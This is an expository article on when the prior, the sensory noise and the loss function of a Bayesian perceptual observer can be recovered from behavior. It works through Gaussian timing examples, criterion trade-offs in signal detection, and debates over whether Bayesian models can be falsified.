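# Identifying priors, sensory noise and loss functions from an observer's behavior

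## The hidden parts of an observer and what it means to identify them

A Bayesian observer model is a mathematical account of how a person turns an unreliable sensory signal into a judgment. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such models to explain systematic errors in perception, such as the tendency to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. The model has three components. The prior is the probability the observer gives to each possible stimulus before sensing anything. The likelihood is how probable the observer takes the incoming signal to be under each possible stimulus. The loss function is the penalty the observer attaches to each possible error.

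An experimenter cannot observe the prior, the likelihood or the loss directly, and has to infer them from a list of stimuli and responses. Different combinations can produce the same responses, which raises the question of when this inference succeeds. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, note that researchers have often avoided the question by fixing one component in advance. Some measure the observer's sensory precision separately, some take the prior from the statistics of natural scenes, and some impose a loss through the rewards of the task.

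### From stimulus to report

Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, asked people to click a mouse button, wait for a yellow dot to flash, and then hold the button down for as long as the wait had lasted. In one block of trials, the wait was 450, 525, 600, 675, 750 or 825 milliseconds, each equally often. After each response, an error bar showed how far off it was. Reproducing a distance has the same structure. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, fit a model of this kind to people's bean bag throws at targets 3 to 11 feet away.

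If the wait on a trial is 750 ms, that duration is the stimulus, s. The person's sense of time yields a measurement, m, which differs from s by a random amount, the sensory noise. The measurement might be 740 ms on this trial and 800 ms on the next trial with the same stimulus.

The person has only the measurement of 740 to go on. Many durations could have produced it, and the likelihood gives the probability of a 740 under each of them. Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023) explain in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* that the likelihood and the spread of measurements come from the same function, p(m | s). When the stimulus s is fixed and m varies, the function describes how measurements are spread over many trials, and when m is fixed and s varies, it is the likelihood for a single trial.

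Multiplying the likelihood by the prior, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, which is the observer's belief about the duration after sensing it. That belief covers a range of durations, and the person can hold the button for only one of them. The choice depends on the loss function L. The observer picks the estimate that makes the expected loss as small as possible:

estimate(m) = the value a that minimizes ∫ L(a, s) p(s | m) ds

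The best estimate is the mean of the posterior if the loss is squared error, the median if it is absolute error, and the mode (the most probable value) if the loss treats every miss as equally bad.

Errors in the hand's movement, called motor noise, then affect the final report. A careful observer may plan for them. In the model of Straub and colleagues, motor errors grow with the size of the movement, and under squared error a person whose movements vary by 10 percent minimizes expected loss by aiming about 1.5 percent short. In timing tasks, "motor noise" also includes noise from the person's internal clock. *Conceptually plausible Bayesian inference in interval timing* points out that a person must time the button press with the same clock that timed the wait, or a similar one, so clock noise affects the report twice.

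### What the experimenter sees

Only the two ends of this chain, the stimulus and the report, are visible from outside. With enough repetitions the experimenter learns the distribution of reports for each stimulus, which Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, treat as the main observable. A model predicts it by averaging over all the measurements that nobody saw:

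p(report | s) = ∫ p(report | estimate(m)) p(m | s) dm

Two useful summaries of this distribution are its bias, which is the average report minus the true stimulus, and its spread. In the 2012 timing experiment, people overestimated the short waits and underestimated the long ones, and the spread of their reports grew roughly in proportion to the duration.

Sensory noise affects the formula in two places. The actual noise sets how much m varies from trial to trial. The noise that observers believe they have sets the width of their likelihood, and therefore shapes estimate(m). Most models treat the two as equal, but people may not know how noisy their own senses are. *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* compared a standard Bayesian observer with one whose assumed noise could differ from the true noise. The second predicted held-out responses better, by 29.8 ± 13.0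 points of log likelihood, although another model in the comparison did better still. Because the assumed noise was a free parameter, the researchers had to fix the model's prior probability at one half to keep the parameters identifiable.

### The Gaussian case

One version of the model can be solved by hand. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the sensory noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the observer knows σ. Multiplying the two curves adds their exponents, so the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

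−(m − s)² / 2σ² − (s − μ)² / 2τ²

This is a quadratic in s, which makes the posterior Gaussian too. Its peak lies where the slope is zero, that is, where (m − s)/σ² = (s − μ)/τ². Solving for s gives

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × μ, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The estimate is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior mean. The noisier the senses are relative to the width of the prior, the smaller the measurement's weight w and the closer the estimate is to the prior mean. A Gaussian posterior has its mean, median and mode at the same point, so every Lp loss (the size of the error raised to a power p) gives the same estimate.

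With numbers close to those of the timing task, the prior might have a mean of 640 ms and a standard deviation of 120 ms, and the sensory noise a standard deviation of 60 ms. The variances are then 14,400 and 3,600, so w = 14,400 / 18,000 = 0.8. For the measurement of 740 ms, the estimate is 0.8 × 740 + 0.2 × 640 = 720 ms, while the true wait was 750 ms.

Over many trials the measurements average out to the stimulus, so the average report is 0.8 × s + 128. A wait of 750 ms yields 728 on average, and a wait of 450 ms yields 488, so the reports are pulled toward the middle, as people's are. The estimates have a standard deviation of w × σ = 48 ms, compared with 60 ms for the measurements, so the observer accepts some bias in exchange for steadier estimates. If the motor noise has a standard deviation of 36 ms, the reports have a standard deviation of √(48² + 36²) = 60 ms.

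Timing noise grows with duration, which violates the assumption that σ is constant. Modelers often make σ constant again by working with the logarithm of the stimulus.

### One set of reports, several observers

An experimenter with unlimited data from this observer would learn that the average report rises by 0.8 ms for each ms of stimulus, that the average report equals the stimulus at 640 ms, and that the reports have a Gaussian scatter of 60 ms. These three numbers describe the data completely, but more than one observer could have produced them. The four observers below all have a prior mean of 640 ms and produce exactly the same distribution of reports for every stimulus.

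| Observer | Prior SD (ms) | Believed sensory noise (ms) | Actual sensory noise (ms) | Motor noise (ms) | Weight w | SD of reports (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 0.8 | 60 |
| B | 150 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0.8 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 45 | 45 | 48 | 0.8 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 60 | 36 | 0.8 | 60 |

A, B and C know their own noise and differ in how much of the scatter comes from the senses rather than the hand. Measuring motor noise in a separate task would distinguish these three, but not A from D, because A and D have the same sensory noise and the same motor noise. D's prior is half as wide as A's, but D also believes its senses are twice as precise as they are. These two differences cancel, so A and D have the same w.

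Identifiability rules out such ties. A part of a model is identifiable if only one value of it can produce the observed behavior, given the assumptions made. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) defines a whole model as identifiable if φ₁ = φ₂ whenever two parameter settings φ₁ and φ₂ imply the same distribution of data. The map from hidden parts to behavior is then one-to-one, so it has a unique inverse.

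The Gaussian observer as a whole fails this test, but the reports do determine two things about it: the prior mean, which is 640 ms, and the ratio of prior width to believed noise, which is 2 in every row of the table. They leave open a family of equivalent models, so the result of such an experiment should be reported as the whole family. Straub and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with a logarithmic version of the model, in which observers knew their own noise. Their method recovered the ratio of prior width to sensory noise but not the two separately, and fixing one at its true value considerably improved the estimate of the other.

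A partial answer of this kind may be enough for a study. Someone who wants to know where a prior peaks doesn't need to know its width. The ties also depend on the experiment's design and on the shapes involved. Hahn and colleagues proved that experiments with two or more levels of sensory noise fully identify most observer models.

### Unlimited trials and a few thousand trials

The four observers in the table make the same predictions, so no number of trials can tell them apart. More often, two candidate observers make different predictions, but the difference is too small for any feasible experiment to detect. Researchers therefore distinguish identifiability in principle, which assumes unlimited trials, from identifiability in practice, which depends on how many trials a laboratory can collect. The timing experiment collected about a thousand test trials per block, after 500 to 1,500 training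 trials.

Systems biologists make the same distinction, between structural and practical identifiability. In their field, perfect data usually means observations without noise. For a perceptual observer, noise is part of what the experimenter wants to recover, so perfect data means knowing the full distribution of reports for each stimulus. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, argue that practical identifiability is the more challenging of the two when modeling experimental data. It also has no universally accepted mathematical definition, according to *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025).

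For observer models, the 2014 framework of Acerbi and colleagues supplies a workable one. They call two observers practically non-identifiable if their distributions of reports are similar for every stimulus in the experiment, and they measure similarity by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero only when two distributions are identical. When one observer generates the data, the other's expected log likelihood falls behind by roughly

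(number of trials) × (average divergence per trial)

If the divergence is 0.001, the expected gap after 1,000 trials is 1, which corresponds to odds of less than 3 to 1 in favor of the true observer, too weak to be convincing. After 10,000 trials the expected gap is 10, and the odds are about 22,000 to 1. If the divergence is zero, the gap stays at zero however many trials there are.

At moderate noise levels, an observer's reports can carry some information about the loss function even when every trial has the same noise level. But in simulations by Hahn and colleagues, 40,000 such trials were not always enough to identify the correct loss function.

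### A good fit and a correct recovery

Experimenters usually judge a model by how closely its predicted biases and spreads match the observed ones. A bad fit suggests that the person is not an observer of the assumed kind. A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because observers A to D would all fit A's data perfectly, and three of the four descriptions would be wrong. Manning and colleagues make the general point that Bayesian models can effectively explain any biases unless the shape of the prior is constrained.

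To test recovery, researchers simulate an observer whose parts are known, fit the model to the simulated reports, and compare the fitted parts with the true ones. Acerbi and colleagues did this for a timing task much like the one above, with 500 trials in each of two ranges of duration. They recovered the mean of the prior reasonably well, but the recovered standard deviation tended to be considerably too low. They traced the error to the trade-off between sensory and motor noise. Running 1,000 trials in a single range helped only slightly, whereas treating the motor noise as already measured removed most of the problem. How well the prior can be recovered also depends on the task. The same analysis of a speed-judgment task, with a high-contrast and a low-contrast condition, recovered the prior well even when believed and actual noise could differ.

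The gap also appears in human data. When Hahn and colleagues fitted a published set of duration reproductions, their model matched both the bias and the growing variability, and did so equally well under every loss function they tried.

These distinctions matter because researchers report the fitted parts as findings about minds. *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* concludes from fitted priors that all of its subjects seemed to substantially overestimate the range of the stimuli. That study fitted discrimination and estimation data together, so its estimate of sensory noise did not rest on the estimation reports alone. *Central tendency effects in time interval reproduction in autism* uses the Gaussian model to simulate people with prior widths from 100 to 400 ms, assuming motor noise of 5 percent. If a clinical group had higher motor noise,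 researchers who fitted a model with that assumption could mistake the extra scatter for a difference in perception.

The 2012 timing experiment led to similar claims. The researchers reconstructed each person's prior and concluded that people learn a smoothed version of the true distribution of durations, with heavier tails, and have trouble learning that a distribution has two peaks. They described these as the priors people would have under the framework's assumptions, and they chose the form of each person's likelihood and loss by comparing several candidates. Two years later, after the simulations, Acerbi and colleagues concluded that reconstructing internal representations in interval timing requires strong experimental constraints, and that claims about which loss people use in such tasks might need further investigation unless independent evidence supports them.

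## Why belief and importance cannot be told apart in a single choice

In the timing example, observer D's narrow prior offset the effect of its mistaken belief about its own noise. A prior can also offset the effect of a loss function, which is easiest to see when the observer has only two possible answers. Someone who often answers "yes" may believe that "yes" is usually right, or may mind wrongly saying "no" more than wrongly saying "yes".

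### One criterion, two causes

Signal detection theory is the standard model of how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a person who looks down a street on a foggy night, hears what might be footsteps, and has to judge whether anyone is there. A "yes" is a hit if someone is there and a false alarm if nobody is. A "no" is a miss if someone is there and a correct rejection if nobody is.

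The model condenses all the evidence into one measurement, m, which tends to be larger when a signal is present. "Noise" is the conventional name for the case without a signal. If V is the value of a right answer and C the cost of a wrong one, the average worth of each answer is

"yes": P(signal | m) × V(hit) − P(noise | m) × C(false alarm)

"no": P(noise | m) × V(correct rejection) − P(signal | m) × C(miss)

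The best answer is "yes" when the first line is larger than the second. Putting the signal terms on one side and the noise terms on the other turns this into

P(signal | m) × [V(hit) + C(miss)] > P(noise | m) × [V(correct rejection) + C(false alarm)]

Each bracket is a stake, the difference between being right and being wrong in that state of the world. By Bayes' rule, each posterior probability equals a likelihood times a prior, divided by p(m). The p(m) cancels, and the rule becomes: say "yes" when

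p(m | signal) / p(m | noise) > [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [V(correct rejection) + C(false alarm)] / [V(hit) + C(miss)]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favors a signal. The right side is the criterion, β, that this ratio has to exceed. *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments* (Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues, 2020) credits the result to Green and Swets (1966).

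The criterion depends on the prior and the stakes only through their product. If an experimenter finds that someone's criterion is 2, that person could be any of the following people.

| Observer | P(signal) | Odds against a signal | Noise stake ÷ signal stake | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects few signals | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dislikes false alarms | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Some of both | 3/7 | 4/3 | 3/2 | 2 |
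| Expects very few signals, dreads misses | 1/11 | 10 | 1/5 | 2 |

Airport baggage screeners are in the same position as the last observer, but with more extreme numbers. As Landy points out, the rarity of bombs gives a screener reason to demand strong evidence before searching a bag, while the harm from missing one is a reason to search on weak evidence. A screener's criterion could therefore look moderate because the belief that a bomb is very unlikely offsets the great importance placed on not missing one.

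### What hits and false alarms do reveal

The same data do separate the observer's senses from everything else. In the standard version of the theory, measurements have a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation whether or not a signal is present. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two means in units of that standard deviation. If the scale for m starts at the noise mean and uses the same units, a criterion of β on the likelihood ratio corresponds to a cutoff on m at

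c = d′/2 + ln(β) / d′

With a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 2, the cutoff is 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. All four observers in the table then say "yes" on 42 percent of signal trials and 12 percent of noise trials.

To estimate d′ and c, the experimenter converts the hit rate and the false alarm rate to z-scores. The z-score of a rate is the value below which that proportion of a standard Gaussian lies. Then d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c is −z(false alarm rate). In Landy's example, a person has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials. The rates are 0.783 and 0.35, so d′ is 1.17 and c is 0.385.

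From these two numbers the formula gives β ≈ 0.79. This person may think that 56 percent of trials contain a signal and care equally about getting both kinds of trial right. Or the person may expect signals on half the trials and care about 1.26 times as much about getting the signal trials right. The two response rates determine only two quantities, sensitivity and the cutoff c, and the cutoff reflects the combined effect of the prior and all four payoffs. More trials make the estimate of c more precise but don't separate the effect of belief from that of value.

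An experimenter can announce the odds and pay for correct answers, but people may not adopt the announced numbers as their own. Their criteria typically move in the right direction and not far enough, a pattern researchers call conservatism. The explanations that Landy and Locke and colleagues discuss locate the shortfall in different hidden parts of the observer:

- The sensory noise may not be Gaussian.
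- People may distort the probabilities they hear.
- They may be reluctant to give up accuracy for points, which changes the effective loss.
- They may overestimate their own sensitivity, which changes the likelihood they use.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, compared the two routes to a criterion directly. Their 319 participants judged which of two squares contained more dots, 100 against 85. On some trials a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The formula prescribes the same shift for both, a factor of 3, yet the reward cues moved people's criteria less. (The likelihood cues were in fact right on 66 percent of trials rather than 75, but participants' criteria did not change between the first and second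 halves of the experiment.)

One possible explanation is that people care about being right as well as about points. If being right is worth one extra point to someone, stakes of 3 and 1 become 4 and 2, and their ratio falls from 3 to 2. An experimenter who assumed that only the announced payoffs mattered would have to attribute the missing part of the shift to participants' false beliefs about probabilities.

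### Confidence as extra evidence

Asking the observer after each answer how likely a signal was might separate the causes. Suppose the evidence falls exactly on the criterion, so that the likelihood ratio is 2. The observer who expects few signals started with odds of 2 to 1 against, and now considers a signal 50 percent likely. The observer who dislikes false alarms started with even odds, and now considers it 67 percent likely. The observer who expects very few signals and strongly dislikes misses considers it 17 percent likely. All three are indifferent between "yes" and "no", but they would report different probabilities.

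Confidence reports can separate priors from payoffs if confidence is the probability of being correct, because priors should then affect confidence and payoffs should not. In an example from Locke and colleagues, a radiologist who knows that a patient smokes should be more willing to report a tumor and more confident in the report. The danger of leaving a cancer untreated is also a reason to report one on weak evidence, but it should not raise the radiologist's confidence, because it doesn't make the shadow on the image more likely to be a tumor.

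Locke and colleagues tested ten people, including three of the researchers. A small striped patch appeared for 70 milliseconds, tilted slightly left or right of vertical, and the participant reported the direction and then high or low confidence. Across seven sessions of 700 trials, the chance of a right tilt was 25, 50 or 75 percent, and the points for correct answers on the two sides were 4 and 2, 3 and 3, or 2 and 4. Confidence reports earned nothing, so participants had no financial reason to distort them.

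None of the ten people matched the ideal pattern. One came close, with confidence that was unaffected by the payoffs, as it should be, but depended too little on the prior. Most of the others fell into two groups. In the first, confidence changed with the payoffs as well as the prior, so people felt surer of the answers that paid more. In the second, it changed with neither. A researcher who treated confidence as a pure measure of belief would mistake the first group's preferences for expectations and conclude that the second group had learned nothing about the odds, although their choices showed that they had.

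Later studies disagree about how much prior information affects confidence. Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026), in *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, asked people whether a noisy pattern was rotated clockwise or counterclockwise from 45 degrees. In some blocks the orientations came from a uniform distribution, and in others only two orientations occurred. This difference should strongly affect an ideal observer's confidence but not its choices. People knew which distribution was in use, and their choices came close to the Bayesian prediction, but their confidence did not seem to depend on the distribution.

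*Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* found nearly the reverse. Its participants underused the prior in their decisions and relied on it more in their confidence reports. The tasks differ, and the prior in the 2026 experiment could not help with the decision, so people may have had little reason to keep it in mind. Even so, the two results make it risky to assume any fixed link between confidence and belief.

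People may not compute a probability when they rate their confidence. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, compared 16 models over three experiments. Models in which confidence follows the strength of the sensory evidence clearly outperformed those in which it follows the posterior probability. If that is right, the experimenter has to learn the rule that produces confidence ratings before using them to separate belief from value.

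### The trade in general

The yes-or-no case is one instance of a trade that exists in every Bayesian decision. Apart from the division by p(m), which is the same for every answer, the expected loss of an answer a is

∫ L(a, s) × p(m | s) × p(s) ds

Now take any positive function of the stimulus, φ(s). Multiply the prior by it and divide the loss by it:

new prior = p(s) × φ(s) / Z

new loss = L(a, s) / φ(s)

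Z is the constant that makes the new prior add up to one, so φ must be a function for which that total is finite. In the integral, φ(s) cancels at every s, leaving

(1/Z) × ∫ L(a, s) × p(m | s) × p(s) ds

The constant 1/Z rescales the expected loss of every answer equally, so the best answer does not change. Because this holds for every measurement, the two observers always make the same choice. In the table above, doubling the prior weight of "noise" and halving the stake on noise trials turns the observer who dislikes false alarms into the one who expects few signals.

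The proof holds for any likelihood. Changing an image's contrast or how long it stays on the screen changes p(m | s) in the same way for both observers, so φ still cancels. Hahn and colleagues' theorem about multiple noise levels applies to Lp losses, which depend only on the size of the error. Without a restriction like this on the loss, testing the two observers at several noise levels cannot tell them apart, whatever the range.

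Acerbi and colleagues describe a three-way version of this ambiguity. If the prior is multiplied by φ₁(s), the likelihood by φ₂(s) and the loss by φ₃(s), the best answer stays the same whenever the product φ₁(s)φ₂(s)φ₃(s) is constant. In principle, a change in the likelihood could therefore also compensate for a change in the prior.

The laws of probability rule this out. For any given stimulus, the probabilities of all possible measurements must add up to one:

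∫ p(m | s) dm = 1 for every s

If an observer's likelihood is a real belief about how measurements arise, it must total 1 over all measurements m for each stimulus s. Multiplying it by φ₂(s) changes that total to φ₂(s), so φ₂(s) must equal 1 for every stimulus, and only the trade between prior and loss remains. The exchange between observers A and D is different because D's likelihood is a proper distribution with too small a standard deviation. The ratio of D's likelihood to A's depends on m as well as s, so it can't be written as a function of s alone.

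### A worked example

Suppose a person judges how far an object lies to the left or right of a center line, in centimeters, with positive numbers to the right. The person's prior is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The loss is the squared error, but errors matter more when the object is on the right, by a factor of exp(0.02 s):

L(a, s) = exp(0.02 s) × (a − s)²

The weight is 1.5 for an object 20 cm to the right and 0.67 for one 20 cm to the left. To move the weight from the loss into the prior, multiply the two exponentials:

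exp(−s²/200) × exp(0.02 s) = exp(−(s² − 4s)/200) = constant × exp(−(s − 2)²/200)

The result is a Gaussian with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation of 10. So this person acts exactly like someone who weighs all errors equally and expects objects to be 2 cm to the right on average.

If both people have sensory noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the weight on the measurement is 100/125 = 0.8. For a measurement of 10 cm, the person with equal weights believes the object is most likely at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 cm and gives that answer. The first person's posterior has a mean of 8.0 cm and a variance of 20 cm². The weighting shifts this person's best answer by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 cm, from 8.0 to 8.4 cm, so both people give the same answer.

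With sensory noise of 10 cm, both answer 6.0. The first person believes 5.0 and shifts the answer by 1.0, while the second believes 6.0. The shift grows with uncertainty, as does the pull of a prior, so adding noise does not separate the two.

They belong to a larger family of observers that give the same answers. A weight of exp(k s) moves the effective prior mean by 100k cm, so a person with a prior mean of −3 and k = 0.05 also belongs to it. At best, the experimenter learns the sum of the prior mean and 100k. Other choices of φ change the shape of the effective prior as well as its position, and can give it a second peak or a heavier tail.

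The prior and the loss can also be confused when the loss depends on the direction of the error rather than on the stimulus. Straub and colleagues simulated a person whose loss was different for overshooting than for undershooting. The simulated responses fell short of the target, as they would under a prior favoring short distances. When they fitted the prior mean and the loss asymmetry together, the two estimates were strongly correlated.

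### May the loss depend on the stimulus?

The exact trade between belief and importance requires a loss that can weight equal errors differently for different stimuli. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that such losses are possible, but their model includes only losses that depend on the difference between the estimate and the true value. Most perceptual models make a similar assumption. It rules out the exact trade, and whether it is realistic depends on the situation.

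The assumption of a uniform loss, where the same error matters equally in every state, often fails outside the laboratory. Misjudging the distance to a car by two meters matters more when the car is close. A baggage screener's mistake annoys a passenger if the bag is harmless but could lead to disaster if it is dangerous. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of an outcome can vary with the state of the world. A uniform loss is more plausible in a laboratory task with equal pay for equal accuracy, though people may bring habits from situations where the stakes were uneven.

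The choice of units can also introduce a dependence on the stimulus. Acerbi and colleagues measure errors on the scale that keeps sensory noise constant, which for durations is roughly logarithmic. For small errors,

(ln a − ln s)² ≈ (a − s)² / s²

A loss that is uniform on the logarithmic scale therefore weights errors in milliseconds by 1/s². An observer who minimizes squared logarithmic error with a flat prior over milliseconds behaves approximately like one who minimizes squared error in milliseconds with a prior proportional to 1/s². Over a range from 450 to 825 ms, this 1/s² prior is 3.4 times as high at the short end as at the long end. Two researchers who assumed these different losses could fit the same reports about equally well but disagree about whether the observer considered short durations much more likely than long ones.

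If the loss depends only on the error a − s, and not separately on the stimulus s, the prior and the loss can no longer be traded exactly. Suppose two observers have losses L₁(a − s) and L₂(a − s), with L₂(a − s) = L₁(a − s)/φ(s). If we vary the stimulus while holding the error at a value where the loss is not zero, neither loss changes. So φ must be constant, and a constant φ leaves the prior unchanged.

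Some ambiguities remain under this restriction. When the posterior is Gaussian, all Lp losses still give the same best estimate, and at a single low level of noise, a different exponent p can still compensate for a different prior. Using rewards to impose a particular loss does not always help either. When Acerbi and colleagues simulated a timing task whose feedback encouraged a narrower loss, which treats all large misses as about equally bad, the recovered priors became considerably worse.

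The restriction also causes errors when it is false, because the fit then attributes the uneven stakes to the prior. In the centimeter example, the experimenter would report that the person expects 2 cm when they don't. Unless the task penalizes equal errors equally, a fitted prior is best read as the product of how probable the person considers each stimulus and how much accuracy about it matters to them.

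### Is every behavior optimal for someone?

Researchers sometimes claim that any behavior is optimal under some prior and some loss. They usually cite the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) state the theorem in two forms in *Observing the Observer (I)*: that every admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one combination of prior and loss, and that every decision rule is, whether admissible or not.

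A decision rule assigns an answer to each measurement. It is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every stimulus and better for some. Wald proved that, for a fixed loss function and under technical conditions, each admissible rule is optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules.

In yes-or-no detection, for example, suppose that being right is better than being wrong whether or not the signal is present. The admissible rules are then the cutoffs, which answer "yes" to every measurement above some point. For any ratio of stakes, dividing the criterion β by that ratio gives the prior odds that make the cutoff optimal. Every choice of stakes therefore has a matching prior, which is the confound in the table.

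Other rules are not optimal under any prior. Someone with a sensitivity of 1 who ignores the evidence and flips a coin gets 50 percent hits and 50 percent false alarms. A cutoff at the noise mean also gives 50 percent false alarms, but 84 percent hits. The coin flipper's rule is therefore inadmissible, and no prior makes it optimal as long as right answers are worth more than wrong ones. No prior justifies saying "yes" to weak evidence and "no" to strong evidence either.

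The broader claim is still true if the loss can be anything, but only trivially. If every answer is equally good, every rule is optimal, including the coin. If the person wants to be wrong, the reversed rule is optimal. These losses explain the behavior by dropping the assumption that the person is trying to answer correctly. The theorem therefore does not show that human behavior is Bayesian. It also does not show that only one pair of prior and loss fits the behavior, and the argument with φ shows that more than one pair always fits when the loss can depend on the stimulus.

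Daunizeau and colleagues accept that more than one pair of beliefs and losses can explain the same behavior. They propose that the experimenter also use Bayesian inference, assigning prior probabilities to the possible parameters of the subject's beliefs and losses. This usually favors one pair. But if two pairs predict identical behavior, the data cannot change their relative probability, so any preference between them comes entirely from the experimenter's assumptions.

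### Are Bayesian models unfalsifiable?

Some critics object to the whole approach because of this freedom. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that modelers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways to fit their data that the models become unfalsifiable. They add that Bayesian theories rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), also cite Jones and Love (2011) for the complaint that the idea of cognition as Bayesian inference is too flexible to test.

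The trade between prior and loss supports only part of this objection. Observers who differ by a factor φ make identical predictions, so adding them to a model does not let it fit more data. They make the fitted prior hard to interpret, but a result that contradicts one of them contradicts them all. The flexibility that troubles Bowers and Davis comes from choosing a new product of prior and loss for each new result. If a modeler has to keep the same product across conditions, the results could contradict the model.

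The experiment by Locke and colleagues is an example of such a risk. ln β is the sum of a prior term and a payoff term, so when priors and payoffs are both uneven, the cutoff should shift by the sum of the shifts that each causes alone. For four of the ten participants it did not, and a model with an extra parameter for the combined condition described them better. This counts against the ideal observer, and it also illustrates the critics' worry, because the extra parameter improves the fit without explaining why the shifts did not add up.

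Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bowers and Davis misdescribe why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and that the two critics do not compare the framework with specific alternatives. As Xue and Rahnev summarize the position behind this reply, a Bayesian model describes the problem a mind has to solve and the best solution to it. On this view, the framework is meant to explain why cognition is the way it is, not to serve as a testable hypothesis about the steps the mind carries out.

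One defense of Bayesian models is that they describe only a problem and its solution. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) fairly objected that modelers often claim more. They quoted a 2006 paper by Norris on reading, which attributes its model's behavior entirely to the assumption that readers approximate optimal Bayesian decision makers. Yet Norris had needed further assumptions before the model could match people's performance at telling words from non-words. The defense also implies that a good fit is not evidence that the person holds the fitted prior, and many studies fit these models to find out what people expect.

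Xue and Rahnev propose testing a narrower claim, that the mind explicitly applies Bayes' rule when it performs a given task. The prior and rewards in such a model may be wrong, as long as the model applies the rule. It can be tested against a model that, for example, only compares the evidence with a threshold, and the data can favor either. If both models predict the same responses, deciding between them requires a condition in which their predictions differ. Xue and Rahnev report that, for confidence judgments, such comparisons have so far favored the models without Bayes' rule.

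A proposed task with tilted patches combines four priors, four reward schemes and four contrasts, 64 conditions in all, to make the competing models distinguishable. This design would show how strongly people respond to announced odds and payoffs, but not what attitudes they brought to the experiment. A private expectation that left tilts are common and a private dislike of wrongly answering "right" would each shift the logarithm of the criterion by the same amount in every condition, so the experimenter could measure only the sum of the two shifts.

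## What reports reveal about sensory noise

The observers whose priors and loss functions traded off against each other all had the same sensory noise. With signal detection theory, an experimenter can measure their sensitivity from hits and false alarms without identifying their priors or loss functions. Reports on a continuous scale make this possible for each stimulus separately, so sensory noise is usually the easiest of the three to recover. The main obstacle is noise added between the estimate and the report.

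### The order of two reports

People are more precise about some stimuli than about others. They can tell two nearly vertical lines apart more easily than two lines tilted by about 45 degrees. Hahn and colleagues describe such differences by writing the measurement as

m = F(s) + noise

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and F is a rising curve called the encoding. Where F is steep, neighboring stimuli produce clearly different measurements. The precision at stimulus s is

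√J(s) = F′(s) / σ

Here F′ is the slope of F, and J is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how well a measurement resolves nearby stimuli. Its inverse square root, 1/√J, is the sensory noise in the units of the stimulus. The discrimination threshold is proportional to this noise.

The experimenter sees neither F nor σ, but can see which of two reports is larger. A larger measurement makes larger stimuli more probable, so it raises the estimate for any smooth prior and any Lp loss. A strong prior brings the estimates closer together and a different loss may shift them, but neither changes their order. Nor does a false belief about one's own noise. Observer D in the timing example believed its senses were twice as precise as they were, but still gave higher estimates for higher measurements. Without motor noise, two reports therefore have the same order as the measurements that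 produced them.

Suppose the experimenter compares reports for a stimulus s with reports for a slightly larger one, s + h. The measurements differ by about h × F′(s) on average, and the difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The probability that the larger stimulus produces the larger report is then

P = Φ(h × √J / √2)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard Gaussian below a value. At h = 0 this probability is one half. The slope of Φ there is 1/√(2π), so P grows with h at the rate √J / √(4π). Rearranging gives the formula that Hahn and colleagues proved:

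√J(s) = √(4π) × (rate at which P(report at s + h exceeds report at s) grows with h, at h = 0)

If reports for two lines 1 degree apart are in the correct order 60 percent of the time, P has risen by 0.10 over 1 degree. Multiplying 0.10 by √(4π), which is about 3.54, gives a √J of about 0.354 per degree. The sensory noise is then 1/0.354, or about 2.8 degrees.

The formula contains neither the prior nor the loss. With it, reports from an estimation experiment can serve as discrimination data, so no separate discrimination experiment is needed. Pairing 100 reports for one orientation with 100 for another gives 10,000 pairs, although pairs that share a report are not independent. The formula is approximate, and its error shrinks exponentially as the noise becomes small. On a circular scale such as orientation, one report can exceed another only locally, so the noise has to be small compared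 with the whole circle.

Noel, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Individuals with autism spectrum disorder have altered visual encoding capacity*, reached the same quantity from the bias and spread of the reports. They used the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise any estimate can be:

√J(s) ≥ (1 + b′(s)) / (standard deviation of reports)

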